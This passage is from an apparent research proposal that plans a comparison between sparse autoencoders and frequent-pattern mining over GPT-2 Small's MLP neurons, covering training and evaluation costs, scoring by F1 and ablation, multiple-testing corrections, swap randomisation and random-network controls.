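Choi and colleagues timed SAE training on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. For GPT-2-sized activations of 768 numbers and a dictionary of 12,288 latents, a top-k SAE took 1.05 microseconds per token, or about nine minutes for 500 million tokens. Their own method, which solves a separate problem for every activation, took ten times as long. The SAE proposed here has eight times as many weights as their top-k SAE, so it would take about 70 minutes if training time grows in proportion. None of these times includes running the language model.

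Scoring an SAE can take longer than training it. On an older RTX 3090 card, Karvonen and colleagues needed about 110 minutes to run all their tests on one SAE, after 152 minutes of preparation that later SAEs could reuse. Without the slowest test, testing took 65 minutes and preparation took 107. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports times for six of the tests on two A800 cards, which add up to 54 minutes per SAE for Gemma-2-2B and 138 minutes for Gemma-2-9B.

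No one appears to have reported how long it takes to mine closed patterns in a language model's neurons. INSIDE-GNN took 59 hours on a table with 20 columns per layer, which suggests that mining could be slow, although that system computed a far more complex score than support.

Using a published SAE can save the computation needed to train one, which matters most for large models. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 14 graphics processors to train SAEs for three Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, and list earlier public collections for the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. But a published SAE is suitable here only if it was trained on the same values that the miner binarises. Their SAEs work on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, and the GPT-2 Small results that Gao and colleagues describe are for the residual stream.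 An SAE on any of these would describe a different vector from the 3,072 hidden neurons. A single published SAE also can't show how much the latents would change with another seed.

### Making the outputs comparable

The analyst should split the text by document, since neighbouring tokens resemble each other. Two samples of ten million tokens each are for mining, a third sample is for choosing settings and matching detectors to concepts, and a fourth is only for the final scores. The SAE trains on a separate 500 million tokens, fifty times as much text as one mining sample. To test the effect of this difference, a second SAE should train on a single mining sample repeated fifty times. If it does much worse than the first, part of any SAE advantage over mining comes from the extra text.

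Both methods should also get a fair amount of tuning. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing several sparsity levels between 20 and 200 active latents per token, because many scores depend on sparsity. They also found that Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at keeping concepts separate. These SAEs train nested dictionaries so that the first few latents must already give a rough reconstruction. A reasonable plan is to train top-k and Matryoshka SAEs at three sparsity levels with three seeds each. At the speeds Choi and colleagues measured, these 18 SAEs would take about 31 hours on one H100. The miner would be run with three activation thresholds (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2) and three minimum supports.

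To compare a latent with a pattern, the analyst treats the latent as on when its value is above zero and off otherwise. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, did this for whole texts, turning about 10,000 latents into yes-or-no indicators and testing which ones differed between groups of survey responses. Binarising discards a latent's strength, which puts the SAE at a disadvantage, so the analyst should also report the SAE's scores with full values to show how much of any difference comes from this step.

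The two lists then need the same number of detectors, with matching firing rates. A longer list has more chances to contain a good match for any concept, and a detector's firing rate limits its score. If a concept is present at 5% of tokens, a detector that fires at 0.1% of tokens can find at most a fiftieth of the tokens where the concept is present. The proposal is to remove near-duplicates from both lists by the same overlap rule, sort the remaining detectors into bands by firing rate (0.01 to 0.1% of tokens, 0.1 to 1%, and 1 to 10%), and draw the same number at random from each band, up to 1,000 in total. Random draws are important because comparing the best patterns with average latents would mostly show the effect of the selection.

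### Defining the scores

For labelled concepts, the score is F1, which combines precision, the share of a detector's tokens that have the concept, with recall, the share of the concept's tokens where the detector fires:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The analyst picks the best detector for each concept on the third sample and calculates its F1 on the fourth. If both steps used the same sample, luck in picking the best of 1,000 detectors would inflate the score.

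Karvonen and colleagues' version, sparse probing, covers 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a text's language or a writer's profession. It picks the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a simple classifier on it. For an on/off detector, that difference equals the difference in firing rates, which weighted relative accuracy also uses to rank patterns. This way of picking latents therefore has the same weakness with rare concepts, and picking detectors by F1 would be better.

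The concepts must be ones that GPT-2 Small represents. Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage in separating concepts on Gemma-2-2B but not on the much smaller Pythia-160M, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents many of the tested concepts only weakly. GPT-2 Small is even smaller, so the analyst should keep a concept only if a linear classifier using all 3,072 activations can detect it well, for example with an F1 of at least 0.8.

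The comparison should also use many concepts, because the differences between methods can be small. On 113 tasks with GPT-2 Small, the best single latent from six of the seven methods that Choi and colleagues compared scored 0.74 or 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. If the difference in F1 between the two methods had a standard deviation of 0.15 across concepts, the average difference would be uncertain by about 0.05 either way with 35 concepts and about 0.03 with 113.

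The other scores need no labelled concepts:

| Score | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of tokens where at least one detector is on |
| Overlap | Each detector's highest Jaccard overlap with another on its own list, averaged |
| Agreement | Each detector's highest Jaccard overlap with a detector from a second run, averaged |
| Description | F1 of a written description on new tokens |
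| Ablation | Change in the model's next-token predictions after removing the detector |

Comparing the two methods by coverage, the share of tokens on which at least one detector fires, is of little use unless their detectors fire at matching rates. A thousand independent detectors that each fire on 1% of tokens would together cover over 99.99% of tokens, while a thousand that each fire on 0.1% would cover about 63%. When the rates match, higher coverage mostly means that the detectors overlap less.

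To measure agreement, the analyst runs the miner on each of its two samples, and trains the SAE once with a new seed and once on new text because the two changes may have different effects. The analyst matches detectors by the tokens where they fire, since patterns have no directions to compare. Matching by tokens instead of direction probably makes little difference. Choi and colleagues compared seven methods on an image model, matching latents once by direction and once by the images they were active on. The rankings were nearly identical. Only second and third place swapped, on one of three measures.

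When SAEBench tests descriptions, it uses 14 text sequences per latent, ten of them random, so a judge who marked every sequence as inactive would usually be right at least 71% of the time, which F1 avoids rewarding. Gao and colleagues also used a method that takes little compute and needs no language model to write or judge the description. It shortens each text to the few final tokens that still activate the latent and replaces every token that makes no difference with a wildcard. The resulting phrases can be tested for precision and recall. The same method works for a pattern if all its neurons have to stay on. The method can only describe wording, so it would miss more abstract features.

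To ablate a pattern, the analyst goes to the tokens where it holds and replaces each of its neurons' activations with that neuron's average. To ablate a latent, the analyst subtracts its contribution from the activation vector and leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place, as Karvonen and colleagues usually did, so that nothing else changes. A larger change to the activations will normally have a larger effect, so the analyst should compare detectors in pairs and shrink the larger change to match the smaller. One SAEBench test can also measure how specific the effect is, by removing the latents most relevant to one concept and checking whether classifiers for other concepts get worse as well.

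### Why millions of candidates guarantee chance finds

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance is at work. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) gives the example of testing 100,000 meaningless patterns at the usual level of 0.05, where about 5,000 would pass. If all 4.8 billion triples were meaningless, about 240 million would pass at that level, and nearly 5,000 would pass even at a level of one in a million.

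The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of patterns the search could have returned. For the triples, this gives 0.05 / 4.8 billion, or about 10⁻¹¹. Common patterns can still pass this threshold. If chance alone predicts 1,250 rows, for example, a triple passes with about 1,500. But the correction could easily eliminate a rare pattern that holds in only a few rows.

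The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the patterns that pass. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k patterns. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) used it to test which SAE latents were more active on one group of prompts than on others, and also required a minimum size of difference. A minimum effect size is even more important in mining, because with ten million tokens even a tiny dependence between neurons will be statistically significant.

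The proposal makes this problem much smaller by splitting the text. The miner searches one sample, and the analyst tests only the 1,000 shortlisted patterns on another. The correction then has to cover only 1,000 tests, however many patterns the miner searched, which gives a Bonferroni level of 0.00005.

A pattern can also pass even though one of its neurons is irrelevant. Hämäläinen and Webb illustrate this with being male, having prostate cancer, and having a name that contains the letter G. The three occur together more often than they would if all were independent, but only because the first two are related. Suppose neurons A, B and C are each on for 5% of tokens, A and B are on together for 2%, and C is unrelated to both. All three are then on together for 0.1% of tokens, which is eight times the 0.0125% expected if all were independent. But 0.1% is also the rate expected if C is independent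 of the pair (2% × 5%), so C adds nothing. To catch this, the analyst divides each pattern into two parts in every possible way and checks that the pattern is always more common than it would be if the two parts were independent. There are three ways to divide a set of three neurons and 15 ways to divide a set of five.

### Swap randomisation

Some tokens turn on many more neurons than others, and neurons can appear related simply because both are on at those tokens. Gionis, Mannila and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing Data Mining Results via Swap Randomization*, control for this by comparing the real table with random tables that have the same row and column totals. They make these tables by swaps. A swap needs two rows and two columns where each row has a 1 in a different one of the two columns:

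| Token | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| t2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The program picks two ones at random in the on/off table and swaps them if possible. Each swap keeps the number of neurons on for each token and the number of tokens each neuron is on for. If a swap isn't possible, the program leaves the table alone but still counts the attempt, so that every table with these totals is equally likely in the long run. After enough swaps, any remaining structure comes from the totals.

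Gionis and colleagues show why the row totals matter with two small tables that have identical columns for items X and Y. In the first table, X and Y occur together in ordinary rows. In the second, they occur together only in rows that are almost all ones. They copied each table ten times, so the pair occurred in 60 rows of each. In 1,000 randomised versions of the first table, the pair occurred 52.4 times on average and never more than 59. In randomised versions of the second, it occurred 63.2 times on average, so 60 was not unusual. A method that shuffled each column separately could not distinguish the two cases.

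They also counted frequent patterns of two or more items in real data, using a different minimum support for each dataset. For randomised tables, they averaged the counts over 500 versions.

| Data | Real table | After swaps | After shuffling each column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' courses | 9,687 | 442 | 149 |
| Fossil sites | 2,828 | 267 | 228 |
| Supermarket purchases | 1,384 | 1,616 | 860 |
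| News-site clicks | 1,436 | 5,645 | 266 |

Column shuffling suggests that all four datasets contain a lot of structure. Swapping confirms this for the course and fossil data. In the supermarket data, however, the row and column totals alone are enough to produce as many frequent patterns as were found, and on average 88% of the real patterns were still frequent after swapping. The click data have fewer frequent patterns than their swapped versions, which suggests that many items tend to exclude one another. This could happen with neurons too, as with neuron 2123 and its seven counterparts in GPT-2.

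It is uncertain how many swaps are enough. Gionis and colleagues found that the number of frequent patterns usually settled after about as many attempted swaps as the table has ones, though the click data needed four times as many. *Summarizing Data Succinctly with the Most Informative Itemsets* (2019) points out that no theory guarantees this, and that computing time limits how many random tables one can make. If 5% of entries are ones, the ten-million-token table has 1.5 billion ones. At the speed of Gionis and colleagues' program, which ran on a desktop computer of the time, making five attempts for each of them would take about 32 hours. A sample of one million tokens would take about three hours, and a faster program on current hardware should need much less time.

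With k random tables, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(k + 1), so reaching 0.00005 would take 19,999 tables. The minP method avoids the need for so many by using only the most extreme result from each table. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* (2009) applied it to frequent patterns with 10,000 random tables per dataset, and found fewer significant patterns when the tables were generated by swaps than when they preserved only column totals.

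For the GPT-2 layer, 199 random versions of a held-out table should be enough. The analyst counts the rows that match each of the 1,000 shortlisted patterns, in the real table and in each random one. Each count is then converted to a score, the number of standard deviations it lies above that pattern's average across the random tables. A pattern passes if its real score is higher than the highest score of any shortlisted pattern in at least 95% of the random tables. Because the shortlist is fixed beforehand, the analyst doesn't have to repeat the mining for each random table.

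*Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness* (2010) provides a first filter that needs less computation and preserves the row and column totals only on average. As in INSIDE-GNN's background model, every entry has its own probability of being 1, so the analyst can calculate a pattern's expected support directly. Once some patterns have passed, the analyst can use *Tell Me Something I Don't Know* (2020) to look for what they don't explain. It extends the swaps so that random tables also roughly preserve the frequencies of chosen patterns.

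Swaps break up the sequence of tokens and every relation between neurons, so a pattern can pass just because two neurons have similar input weights or because one common word turns both on. Passing shows that the neurons really fire together, but not that the model has learned anything interesting.

### Untrained networks and random groups

The analyst therefore also runs both methods on a GPT-2 Small with random weights, adjusting the thresholds so that neurons fire as often as in the trained model. Only the amount by which the trained model outscores the random one counts as evidence of learned features. This control requires training at least one more SAE, which takes as much compute as each of the others.

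For each mined pattern, the analyst draws random groups with the same number of neurons and similar firing rates. If removing a random group changes the predictions as much as removing the pattern's neurons, those neurons are not an especially important set. The equivalent control for an SAE is a set of random directions, with cut-offs chosen so that they fire as often as the latents. Random groups alone were too easy a comparison in Balogh's study, so some comparison groups should combine the neurons that individually predict a concept best, without any search for patterns.

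Single neurons are the most important baseline, because a pattern is only useful if it detects a concept better than its best neuron does alone. Karvonen and colleagues use similar baselines for SAEs: individual residual-stream coordinates and the directions found by principal component analysis. In their sparse probing tests on Gemma-2-2B, every SAE clearly beat the individual coordinates, which scored 0.65.

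### Which results would favour each method

Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining such scores into one number, because any weighting would be arbitrary. It is better to decide in advance what each outcome would mean. In this comparison, a difference in average F1 counts if it is at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

The result would favour mining if patterns detected held-out concepts at least as well as latents, were more consistent across samples than SAEs were across seeds, and clearly beat both single neurons and random groups. Patterns would then be as useful as latents and have definitions that anyone can check. The case would be stronger if patterns also detected some concepts that no latent matched, since a larger or better SAE might miss those too.

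The comparison would favour the SAE if its latents had higher F1 and description scores even after binarising, particularly for rare concepts. It would also favour the SAE if most latents had no close match among all the mined patterns, before pruning, but still had clear descriptions and measurable effects on predictions. That would suggest that the features are spread over too many neurons for short patterns to capture. If latents scored higher only with their full values, the patterns would be losing because they discard magnitudes, and the next step would be to try a second threshold for each neuron.

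Patterns could well prove more reproducible than latents but cover only a small part of what the latents detect. It would then make sense to train an SAE first and use mining to look for short definitions of its latents in terms of neurons. If neither method did better than single neurons, or if both scored as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, the comparison would give no reason to prefer either method for this layer.
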